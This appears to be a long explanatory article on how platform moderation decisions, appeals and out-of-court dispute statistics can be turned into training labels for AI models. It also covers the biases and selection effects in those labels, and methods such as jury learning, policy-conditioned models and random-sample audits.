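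The improvement is plausible. A model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and it can apply a long policy to every post, while some human moderators have less than a minute for each case. Meta reported in 2025 that new language models beat its existing automated and human review at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. But impersonation is a question of fact, and there may be no factual answer to whether a joke about tyres is a serious threat. Some Meta employees have also warned that the change is happening too fast and with too little oversight.

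### Training on another model's labels

When a developer trains one model on another model's moderation decisions, researchers call the model that made the decisions the teacher and the other the student. If the teacher predicts that a post violates the platform's policy, the platform removes the post and stores the result, and the developer trains the student to predict "removed". This can happen without anyone in the community or at the company reading the post. The label shows how the teacher applied a company's rule, which is weaker evidence of a social norm than a moderator's judgment.

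A teacher can have the same error rate as human reviewers and still do more damage, because its errors may follow a pattern. Suppose tired reviewers wrongly remove 100 of 1,000 harmless comments at random, while a filter removes the 100 that contain "tren". Both sets of labels are 90% correct. A student trained on the reviewers' labels could learn to ignore the mistakes, because every kind of harmless comment usually stays up. If it were trained on the filter's labels instead, it would learn that "entrenched" is forbidden. A language model is much less crude than the filter, but it could consistently mistake a particular dialect or style of humour for abuse.

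Repeated review also loses much of its value if the same model does it. Two people who each get 10% of clear cases wrong, independently, would both be wrong in only 1% of them. Two copies of one model, given the same post and instructions, will usually make the same mistake, so both may be wrong in nearly 10%, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A different model may help, but models that learned from similar data can make the same mistakes.

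When people check fewer removals, the records can look more accurate while becoming less accurate. Suppose software wrongly removes 1,000 comments. If people check 80% of them and restore every one they check, the log shows 800 disputes, and 200 wrong labels remain. If people check only 40%, the log shows 400 disputes, and 600 wrong labels remain. A developer who treated the dispute rate as an error rate would think the software had improved.

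The same problem can affect a platform's published statistics. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure the prevalence of violations. If the measurement model misses the same violations as the enforcement model, the platform will appear to have fewer violations than it does. The platform needs people to label a random sample, including cases on which the models agree.

Labels from a model are still useful because a model can judge ten years of posts under one version of a rule, which would remove the contradictions caused by policy changes. It can also give a probability instead of just "removed", so developers can see which cases are borderline. To use these labels, a developer needs to know which model and instructions produced them. The EU database records whether a decision was automated, but its published fields don't include the model's name or version, so a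 developer who finds a systematic error in one model can't identify the other labels it produced.

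## Reading appeal outcomes

An appeal gives a developer a second judgment on a label, sometimes the first made by a person. If people decide the appeals, their judgments can expose mistakes that moderation software makes repeatedly. But appeals cover only contested decisions, and reviewers usually apply the platform's rules whether or not the community agrees with them.

### What a reversal or a refusal shows

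The platform may restore Marta's post about flat tyres because the first reviewer misapplied the rule, because the post is borderline, or because the rule has changed since. Marta may also have explained her group's running joke. In that case, "kept" is the right label for the post together with her explanation, and a model trained on the post and label without the explanation may learn that real threats to damage vans are fine.

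A marketplace seller might win an appeal by correcting the listing. The original decision and the appeal decision would then both be right, but a developer who applied the appeal outcome to a stored copy of the original listing would relabel a violation as acceptable.

A refused appeal is strong evidence that the removal was right if an independent reviewer heard the user's side and still agreed with it. That may rarely have happened on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that users of both platforms could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promised changes legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Refusals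 from before the change mostly show that a second reviewer, or the same software, reached the same decision from the same words.

### Who appeals

Users appeal only if they know they can, think they might win and care enough to try.

Many users don't know that an outside body can review a platform's decision. Ireland's media regulator has certified one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other services. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, platforms have made no progress in telling users that these bodies exist. TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but didn't answer a follow-up letter in December. Language is another barrier, because the Centre can review a post in Slovak but the user has to fill in the form in one of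 seven other languages.

Users who don't understand a removal can't easily judge whether an appeal would succeed, and over a third of the Reddit users whom Jhaver and colleagues surveyed didn't know why their post was removed. Platforms also penalise people who complain too often without good reason. According to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis on a personal website, the largest platforms reported 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube.

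How much people care about an enforcement decision depends on what they lost. Of the 12,400 disputes that Appeals Centre Europe could accept in its reporting year, 44% came from people who wanted an account back and only 16% from people who wanted their own content back. A banned user may lose friends, photos and income, but a two-line comment is easy to replace. Appeals are therefore likely to be scarcest for the everyday remarks that a developer would most like to learn norms from.

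The price of an appeal also matters. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which an outside dispute process made a platform's decisions more accurate, but only when users paid a substantial fee that was refunded if they won. All eleven certified bodies in the EU are now free to users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. Their partnership works with the platforms that pay for these disputes, which may bias their argument, but a fee would clearly change who appeals.

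If V is what a restored post is worth to a user, c is the fee and p is the user's estimate of the chance of winning, an appeal is worthwhile when p × V is greater than (1 − p) × c. This means:

p > c ÷ (V + c)

If a post is worth €10 to a user and the €5 appeal fee is refunded when the user wins, appealing is worthwhile only if the user sees at least a one-in-three chance of success. With no fee, any chance is enough to justify an appeal, apart from the time it takes. An appeals body that charged a fee would therefore receive fewer hopeless cases and probably reverse a larger share of the decisions it reviewed, even if the platform's moderation stayed the same.

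### The EU totals

In *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026), the European Commission counted 165 million decisions that users had contested through platforms' internal complaint systems. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

Users seem to contest only a tiny share of platforms' decisions, very roughly 1% if the six months with 3.8 billion decisions were typical.

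The 30% figure also combines very different businesses. Maynard calculated from the largest platforms' own reports that they fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025.

| Service | Share of decided complaints reversed |
|---|---|
| SHEIN | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 9.6% |

The marketplaces' high rates mostly concern decisions about products, such as restoring a listing for a lamp, which have little bearing on how people should treat one another. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that its second reviewers rarely disagree with the first, or that it receives many hopeless complaints. Its 1.52 million suspensions for unfounded complaints fit the last explanation, although YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded. Google Search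 reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes, so the overall rate excludes them.

### From appeals to an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts. Users appeal 50 of the removals and the platform reverses 15. If the 15 reversals are right, at least 1.5% of the removals were wrong. A developer can treat 30%, the share of appeals that succeeded, as an upper limit on the error rate only by assuming that the platform was right to refuse the other 35 appeals and that the 950 unappealed removals were wrong no more often than the 50 appealed ones.

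Where the true figure lies depends on how strongly mistakes attract appeals. If users appeal wrong removals k times as often as correct ones, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, then:

wrong removals ÷ correct removals = (15 ÷ 35) ÷ k

| How often users appeal wrong removals, compared with correct ones | Share of all 1,000 removals that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 46% |
| Equally often | 30% |
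| 3 times as often | 12.5% |
| 10 times as often | 4.1% |
| 28 times as often | 1.5% |

All five rows are consistent with the same record of 50 appeals and 15 reversals.

The true figure is 1.5% only if users appealed every wrong removal. Some users never notice that their comment was removed, and others don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. The Reddit user whose comment was removed over the word "entrenched" may well not have appealed.

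The upper estimate of 30% is often too high, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. But the true error rate can also exceed 30%. Spammers and professional sellers may routinely appeal every removal, including the correct ones, while a speaker of a dialect that the software often misreads may have stopped appealing after several refusals. If enough users behave like this, the removals that nobody appealed will be wrong more often than the ones that were appealed.

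Reviewers also make mistakes on appeal. Suppose 20 of the 50 appealed removals were wrong, and the platform reversed 14 of them along with one correct removal. The record would still show 15 reversals, but at least 2% of all removals would be wrong, and the platform would have upheld a wrong removal in 6 of the 35 appeals it refused, or 17%.

This is the selective labels problem again, but here users choose which cases are reviewed again. More appeals of the same kind wouldn't solve it, so to narrow the range, a developer needs people to judge a random sample of the 950 removals that nobody appealed.

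### A year of disputes at Appeals Centre Europe

Outside review avoids having a platform judge its own decisions, but very few cases reach it. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Decisions | Number | Share that went against the platform |
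|---|---|---|
| Reviewed: content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Reviewed: content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reviewed: accounts suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All reviewed decisions | 2,907 | 59% |
| All decisions, including defaults | 10,285 | 88% |

A developer could easily misread these data, as the last row shows. In 7,378 cases the platform didn't send the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default without seeing it. Together with the 1,714 platform decisions that the Centre overturned after review, that makes 9,092 of 10,285 outcomes in the user's favour, or 88%. If the platforms had been right in every default case, the figure would be 17%. A default shows only that the platform failed to supply the content, so the label should stay as uncertain as it was before the dispute.

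The same confusion may affect other statistics. Maynard found that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, and suggested that stronger cases might be more likely to reach that stage or that platforms might be too easy on themselves. Defaults are a simpler explanation for much of that figure, since the Centre's rate rises from 59% to 88% when defaults are included. The European Commission reported that outside bodies had overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases for the first half of 2025.

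Suspensions produced most of the defaults. Users sent the Centre more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find it, or sent only the profile's short biography. The 35% rate therefore comes from a small and possibly unusual group. A platform can most easily supply the content when a single clear post led to the ban. In one case TikTok sent a post praising someone for throwing a brick into a flat, and the Centre upheld the suspension. Wrongful bans that weren't based on such a post would rarely reach review.

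The 63% for content left up has a different bias. Three organisations in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium that campaign against hate speech sent over 1,000 of the disputes behind it, or nearly half. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of their cases. These groups know the rules well and look for posts that platforms have missed. Their success shows that serious violations stay up, but not how common they are among all posts labelled "kept".

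These campaigns also skew the corrections towards removal. The Centre overturned about 1,350 decisions to leave content up and about 300 decisions to remove it. A developer who retrained a model on the corrections alone would give it more than four times as many examples of posts that should come down as of posts that should stay. The model might become much stricter, mainly because campaign groups file disputes in bulk and people whose comments are removed usually don't.

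The overturn rate after review rose to 74% in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), which covers October 2025 to September 2026. The platforms may have become less accurate, but the mix of cases also changed. The Centre began accepting disputes about fraud in December 2025 and had decided only 45 about scams left up by the end of March. According to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*, the newer report includes more than 1,000 such cases, and the Centre found violations in 86% of them. If the rate for everything else had stayed at 59%, scams would have had to make up about 56% of the reviewed cases to raise the overall rate to 74%. The Centre was already reviewing almost 3,000 cases a year before its workload grew, so scams probably explain only part of the rise.

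A new procedure could lower the Centre's overturn rate without any improvement in moderation. Users can now let a platform change its decision when the Centre first contacts it. If platforms correct their obvious mistakes at that point, the Centre will review fewer cases that are easy to overturn.

The Centre's own judgments could also be wrong. Users choose which body hears their dispute, so a body might attract more paid work by siding with them. Appeals Centre Europe's *We're here to help* says that reviewers' pay doesn't depend on how they decide, which answers part of this concern. The Centre also upheld 41% of the platform decisions it reviewed, including all 19 decisions to leave up content reported under a platform's rules on restricted goods.

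### What the reviewers compare a decision with

Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, including any standards or exceptions it applies with reference to human rights. It doesn't judge whether those policies are good or whether the people in the conversation share them. A reversal therefore mostly makes a label match the platform's rules more closely. Internal appeals have the same limit, since platforms almost always enforce their own terms.

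In one case, Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer who had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, in line with the rules, and Meta did so. A developer can now be fairly sure that the photo complies with Meta's policy, but nobody in the dispute had to decide whether Czech users would find it acceptable in a hiking group.

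The gap is wider where a rule is looser than common manners. Suppose someone reports the sentence "Gay people are mentally ill" on Facebook, Meta leaves it up, and the dispute goes to the Centre. Meta's current rules allow the sentence, so the Centre would probably uphold the decision. The data set would then contain a "kept" label that the Centre had independently confirmed, even if almost everyone who read the post found it contemptible.

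When a platform's rule matches the social norm, reversing a wrong decision makes the label a better guide to both. After a Champions League match in March 2026, a non-profit disputed hundreds of racist posts on Instagram, many of them comparing Black footballers to monkeys. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 of the posts and found that all of them should come down. These corrections would be useful for training a chatbot, but they might never appear in Instagram's records, because the Centre's decisions don't bind platforms. Several of the posts were still up. The Centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases from the three campaign groups, and it knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

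The Oversight Board can go further because it also examines Meta's rules. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. When the Centre launched in October 2024, the Board said the Centre would give every eligible user a decision, while the Board would keep selecting "emblematic cases" from around the world. The two bodies' opinions aren't entirely independent. ABC News' *Facebook, YouTube and TikTok users in Europe get forum* reports that the Board provided €15 million to start the Centre, whose head used to be the Board's director.

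The Board's reversal rate can't be used to estimate how often enforcement decisions are wrong, because of the way the Board chooses cases. If it picked five disputes about one ambiguous slogan and reversed all five decisions, the rate would be 100%, but we would learn nothing about the thousands of appeals the Board had passed over.

The Oversight Board's opinions can still affect far more labels than a ruling on one post. After the Board persuaded Meta to end its ban on "shaheed", developers had reason to distrust every removal made under the old rule, including those upheld on appeal.

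The Board's standard draws on human rights principles, which limit what a powerful company should suppress, so it differs from a social norm. The Board might restore a cyclist's post sneering at a beginner's bike even though his cycling group expects its members not to behave like that. The Board's reasoning can be more informative about norms than its verdict. For example, its account of how Arabic speakers use "shaheed" is evidence of what they consider ordinary speech.

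## Building and testing a training set

Successful appeals correct only the few labels that someone contested. To build a usable training set, a developer has to decide what the labels should mean, sort the records accordingly and collect the judgments missing from the records.

In an invented example, members of a cycling forum post 10,000 comments in a year, most in English and some in Spanish. Moderators or their software remove 300 comments at least once, moderators approve another 200, and nobody reviews the remaining 9,500. The forum gives a developer all the text and the full moderation log. The quickest way to build a training set would be to label the 300 comments "removed" and the other 9,700 "kept".

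### Stating what the model should learn

The developer should start by writing down the question that each label answers. For a moderation filter, it could be "Would this forum's moderators remove this comment?" For a chatbot that should understand the group's norms, it could be "Would most members find this comment unacceptable?" The log only contains answers to the question about moderators.

Suppose the developer is building the chatbot. Of the 300 removals, 100 concern advertising, duplicate posts and for-sale notices without a price, as do 40 of the approvals. The developer sets these 140 comments aside, which leaves 200 removals and 160 approvals about what members may say.

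### Attaching the context of each decision

Each remaining comment needs enough context for someone else to understand the decision. One record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comment | "You ride like you want to die, mate." |
| Thread | Reply to a friend's video of a fast descent |
| Rule text | "Don't wish harm on other members" (version of 1 March) |
| Community and language | Road cycling section, English |
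| Decisions | 3 May: keyword filter removes it, moderator A restores it. 4 May: moderator B removes it |
| Appeal | 6 May: the author explains the joke, moderator C restores it |

A data set with only the final label would record "kept". The full record also shows that the moderators disagreed and that moderator C had information the others may have lacked.

Real logs often have gaps in these fields. *The Gray Area* had interpretable reasons for only about 594,000 of its 3.7 million comments (16%), and those reasons had 29,000 different wordings. It told software from people by checking usernames for strings such as "auto" and "bot", which would misclassify a human moderator called Abbott as software. If the log doesn't give a rule, the developer should leave the field empty, because nobody could later tell a guessed rule from a recorded one.

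The community field can greatly affect accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained one model on pooled comments from 60 Reddit communities, without labels for which community each comment came from. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.90 for models trained on each community separately.

With the fields filled in, the forum's 200 removals fall into five groups:

| What the record shows | Comments | What the developer should do |
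|---|---|---|
| A moderator applied a current rule and nobody reversed the decision | 95 | Use the label, together with the rule |
| A filter removed the comment and no person checked it | 50 | Get a human judgment |
| A moderator applied an old ban on swearing | 30 | Keep the old rule attached |
| A moderator read a machine translation from Spanish | 15 | Ask Spanish speakers to judge the original |
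| The author won an appeal | 10 | Keep both decisions and the explanation |

### Using approved comments as the "kept" class

Researchers often fill the "kept" class with whatever is still online. For their prevalence study, Park and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of removed comments and comments that neither moderators nor the people who wrote them had taken down. In the forum's raw data, moderators approved only 200 of the 9,700 "kept" comments. Samory's classifiers, when trained on comments that moderators had never reviewed, would have removed over half of the comments moderators approved.

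The developer therefore uses the 160 relevant approvals as the "kept" class and treats the 9,500 never-reviewed comments as unlabelled.

Some publishers review every comment, so their records don't have this problem. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) uses data from a large German newspaper whose staff checked all 256,173 comments before publication and rejected 16,850. The New York Times trained its Moderator system on 16 million comments that people had moderated over ten years, according to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*. These labels still follow a publisher's standards, and the German newspaper checked comments partly to avoid legal trouble.

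### Judging a random sample afresh

To find out what the 9,500 unlabelled comments contain, the developer draws 500 of them at random and mixes them with the 360 reviewed ones. Five members who have never moderated judge each comment, seeing its thread but not the outcome. They say whether most members would find the comment unacceptable and, separately, whether it breaks the current rules. The 4,300 sets of answers take about 72 hours at a minute each.

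| Comments | Number judged | 0–1 judges find it unacceptable | 2–3 judges | 4–5 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 200 | 50 | 40 | 110 |
| Approved | 160 | 115 | 30 | 15 |
| Never reviewed | 500 | 480 | 12 | 8 |

Each comment in the random sample represents 19 never-reviewed ones (9,500 ÷ 500), so the eight that nearly all judges rejected suggest about 152 such comments among the 9,500. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from about 80 to 300. If it is 152, the forum had 277 clearly unacceptable comments and moderators removed 110 of them, or 40%. A stratified sample could narrow the range.

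The judges also saw little wrong with 50 of the removed comments. Suppose 20 of these broke a rule against criticising the bicycle brand that sponsors the forum. The moderators applied the rule correctly, but it isn't a norm the members share.

A developer might have a language model judge the sample to save money, but this is risky. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that all seven language models they tested were biased toward flagging comments with words like "you". They compared model labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without such a word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%.

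A training set labelled this way could teach a chatbot that addressing someone directly is rude. Overall agreement with human labels wouldn't reveal the problem, and showing Haiku the comment each reply answered made one of the resulting distortions worse. Yue and Vance recommend using the model to choose which comments people label, then correcting its predictions with those labels. Because they know each comment's chance of selection, they can correct the estimates even if the model is badly biased.

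### Keeping disagreement

The forum's judges split two to three, or three to two, on 82 comments. A majority vote would label some of these acceptable and others unacceptable, although a single vote separates them. The developer can train the model to predict the share of judges who object instead. If s is that share and p is the model's estimate, the training loss is:

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

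This is lowest when p equals s, so a comment that two of five judges reject gets a target of 0.4. With only five votes, though, the share of all members who would reject it could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 77%. The developer should therefore store the individual votes and refine the estimate as more come in.

Individual votes also show who disagrees. Much of the later work on modelling dissent follows the approach of *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). Its model predicts how each annotator in a data set would judge a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their answers and combines the results into a verdict.

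The choice of jury can decide the outcome. In the earlier example of a forum with 90 men and 10 women, nine of the women and five of the men objected to a sexist joke. A 12-person jury with six women would contain 5.7 objectors on average, and one with seven women would contain 6.6. Changing one seat therefore changes the typical majority verdict. Jury learning makes this choice explicit, but the developer still has to justify it.

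*Venire* (2024) applies similar ideas to moderation. It describes a tool that lets moderators send a comment to a panel of colleagues and shows them a model's prediction. All six moderators who discussed the panels said they started one when unsure of the best decision. A developer could use the panel votes as extra judgments on the comments where a single label is least reliable.

### Learning from decisions, policies or communities

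The developer also has to choose what information to give the model during training. The simplest method uses only the comments and the moderators' decisions, as Kim and colleagues did when they trained BERT on Reddit removals. A model trained this way learns unwritten rules along with moderators' habits and mistakes.

A model can instead learn to apply a written policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge whether a text breaks the policy supplied with it. Their method, contradictory-example training, pairs the same text with policies that give it opposite labels. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech and harassment, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they added versions with small changes, such as dropping one protected group. A model can't succeed on this data by learning which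 texts look offensive, because the right answer depends on the policy.

None of CoPE's labels came from a platform's enforcement record. The researchers had an AI model reword each policy and used a GPT-4-based tool to label texts under both wordings. People reviewed the texts whose labels differed, and the researchers revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

CoPE scored an F1 of 0.91 on hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger model that newer ones have since overtaken. But the researchers made the test labels the same way as the training labels, which may have favoured CoPE. On an outside hate speech data set, both models scored 0.84. CoPE scored lower on harassment, at 0.73, and the researchers tested it only in English.

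The cycling forum's 30 removals for swearing would suit this method. Each comment could appear once with the old rule and the label "removed", and again with the current rule and the label the fresh judges gave it. The comment about riding like you want to die would not suit it, because Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded policies that require a reader to infer the author's intentions.

A community with few records of its own can use records from other communities. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained seven small language models, each on past removals from a different Reddit community, and another five on kinds of violation, such as incivility and spam. For a new comment, the system estimates which of these models are most relevant and combines their votes.

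The system was tested on 30 communities that had supplied no training data. The best version with community experts had a micro-F1 of 0.72, which normally equals the share of correct answers on a yes-or-no question. The best version with violation experts reached 0.67. A single model trained on all seven source communities reached 0.66, and GPT-4o, without training on removals, reached 0.52.

The community experts were less consistent than the violation experts. In one version, their scores ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a gaming community, while the violation experts scored between 0.58 and 0.69. One community's moderation decisions seem to transfer best to communities with similar norms. A private conversation with a chatbot may not resemble any of these communities, but MoMoE would still give some community's expert the most weight.

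| Method | What each example contains | After a rule change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions alone | Comment and decision | Retrain on new decisions | Mixes rules, habits and mistakes |
| Policy plus examples | Policy, comment and label | Supply the new policy | Misses what the policy leaves unstated |
| Community experts | Comment, decision and community | Retrain the affected experts | Needs a similar community |

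### Instructions and examples on Bluesky

A developer can also put the policy or past decisions in a general-purpose model's prompt, without further training. In September 2026, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared the two in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using 4,000 posts from the social platform Bluesky. The posts fell into four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, unmoderated posts that closely resembled the moderated ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

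With instructions, the models received up to 3,000 words of policy. With examples, they received short definitions, ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, and ten safe posts. The most typical examples of each label worked best. The table shows the F1 scores on random posts.

| Model | Full instructions | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
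| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it missed most violations. All these scores rest on very few cases. The reported recall figures are consistent with 24 violations among the random posts. If that is right, Gemini found 16 of them with either method, and raised 13 false alarms with instructions and 14 with examples. The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 would then come from one false alarm. The difference in cost is clearer. Using examples cost 2.7 times as much as using instructions with Gemini, and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

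The models did much worse when the researchers showed them the Bluesky-moderated posts most similar to the one under review, because the models flagged too much. The safe examples in these prompts came from official accounts. None were offensive-looking posts that a moderator had approved, which may explain part of the over-flagging.

Detailed rules helped the models on Bluesky, but in Kim and colleagues' Reddit study, ChatGPT did slightly worse on average when given the rules. This may be because Majumdar and colleagues based their labels on Bluesky's written definitions, while the Reddit labels came from moderators who also followed unwritten rules. The official rules still helped in some Reddit communities, raising ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 in the fantasy football community.

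### Following a policy without holding its values

A model like CoPE applies whichever policy it is given. It should flag the sentence "Gay people are mentally ill" under Meta's February 2024 rules and allow it under the January 2025 rules. Neither answer shows how the model would talk about gay people without a policy.

Chakrabarti and colleagues intended this separation, writing that their data set "deliberately precludes the internalization of any coherent set of values". CoPE only outputs a label, so it never has to choose what to say. But a chatbot may be asked to write a wedding speech with no rule in the prompt about cruel jokes. Whether it includes one depends on the values it acquired in the rest of its training.

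Enforcement records can teach a chatbot to apply a platform's rules without setting standards of its own. But a model that follows any policy it is given will also follow a bad one, and Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that authoritarian governments could use such models for censorship.

### Tests that could show failure

Before training, the developer should set aside some of the data for testing, splitting it by thread so that replies from one argument don't appear in both the training and test sets. A test set of a fifth of the forum's 860 judged comments would have 172, including about 27 that nearly all judges rejected. Missing one of those violations would lower recall by almost four percentage points, so a real test set should be larger.

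**Approved posts that look offensive.** The judges saw little wrong with 115 of the approved comments, so about 23 would be in the test set. If the model rejects 12 of them, it has probably learned to react to heated language. Bland posts can't reveal this. In the Bluesky study, none of the main models given the full policy flagged any posts from the verified organisations, but they still wrongly flagged some random posts.

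**The same post under old and new rules.** The developer gives the model a comment that contains swearing, first with the old ban on swearing and then with the current rules. The model passes the pair only if it gets both answers right. Where the answers should differ, a model that always answers "removed" gets half of them right but passes no pairs. For a chatbot, the developer should also check whether this training changed how it behaves in conversations with no policy in the prompt.

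To test whether the model treats two languages alike, fluent speakers write 50 pairs of equivalent comments in English and Spanish. Suppose the model treats both comments the same in 40 pairs, rejects only the Spanish comment in nine, and rejects only the English comment in one. If it were equally likely to reject either language in those last ten pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

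**Agreement with an independent survey.** The developer asks people who supplied no training labels to judge a new sample, then compares their answers with the model's predictions. If the model predicts that 90% of members will object to a group of comments, about 90% should. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that when Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the survey's participants agreed. The developer should also report results by group, since the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+ as for other participants, other things being equal.

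### The audit of reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) describes a demanding version of the test with offensive-looking posts. The researchers used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective.

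The systems agreed poorly with the annotators' majority, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the annotators less than chance would predict. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that called every post reclaimed would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation were right more often, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, designed mainly to catch harmful requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

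The definitions helped some models and made others worse. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma improved most, from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more likely to miss real abuse. Models that explained their answers began to repeat words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", even when they called a post derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't replace knowledge of the context.

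The comparison may be unfair to the models. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group concerned. The basic prompt didn't mention this, but the prompt with definitions did. Some of the errors with the basic prompt may therefore come from the missing assumption, and some of the improvement from adding it. The tested models are also well behind the best current ones.

Chance and Chang don't identify any of the nine systems as trained on enforcement records, so their results can't show whether such training helps. A model trained on approvals by a community's own moderators might recognise reclaimed slurs better, while one trained on removals by a keyword filter would probably do worse.

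### Whose judgments count

Fresh judgments also depend on who gives them. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, September 2026) analysed 501,540 ratings that 16,221 Americans gave to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When judging the same comments, women wanted removal slightly more often than men (33% against 30%). Asian (39%), Black (35%) and Hispanic (33%) respondents all wanted removal more often than white respondents.

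Chen and Lee used these answers to simulate moderation. They drew a team of 20 respondents and, for each comment, used the answer of one member who had rated it to decide whether it stayed. They then measured how much the average toxicity of the comments fell, as rated by each group, and repeated this 2,000 times for each mix of moderators. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity as rated by women shrank from 22.5% to 12%.

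A team that mirrored the US population still protected some groups less than others. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than other users until lesbian, gay and bisexual people made up more than about 40% of the team. Black users got the least protection of any racial group, even with a representative team.

Part of this effect could come from the method. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the person who decided on it might also have supplied their group's only toxicity rating. That would make moderators seem to protect their own group. But the pattern persisted when Chen and Lee estimated votes for people who hadn't rated the comment, so the method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study measures only the toxicity that remains, not the harm of removing acceptable comments.

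The cycling forum could easily have the same problem. If women are 10% of its members, five judges drawn at random will include no women 59% of the time. The developer should recruit extra women to judge comments about women and record their votes separately. Chen and Lee suggest jury learning as a way to control whose standards a model learns.

Their simulation doesn't involve enforcement records either. Of the systems in this section, only a few learned from moderators' decisions:

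| System | Source of the judgments | Did it learn from enforcement decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times's Moderator | Comments moderated by hand | Yes |
| MoMoE | Reddit removals from 2016–17 | Yes |
| Models given examples on Bluesky | Bluesky's past decisions | Only from examples in the prompt |
| CoPE | An AI labelling tool, with human checks | No |
| Systems in the audit of reclaimed slurs | Varies by system | None identified |
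| Chen and Lee's simulated teams | Survey answers | No |

### What correction cannot do

The developer can give each of the eight unacceptable comments from the random sample a weight of 19, to represent similar comments that nobody reviewed. But weighting works only for kinds of comment that the sample contains. If five of the 9,500 never-reviewed comments reveal where a member lives, a random sample of 500 has a 76% chance of missing all five.

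Searching for posts similar to past removals helps only with familiar kinds of violation. Majumdar and colleagues searched 40 million Bluesky posts this way, and 35% of the 1,000 unmoderated posts they selected broke the rules. A violation unlike anything Bluesky had moderated would probably not have been among them. To find such cases, the developer has to ask members what bothers them, draw larger samples or have people write examples.

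Correcting errors still leaves labels that reflect the platform's rules. The forum's moderators correctly applied its written rules when they removed all 20 comments that criticised its sponsor, a bicycle brand, so a perfect audit against those rules would confirm every label. A model trained on those labels would learn that criticising the brand is unacceptable. The developer can detect this only because the judges also said what most members would find unacceptable.
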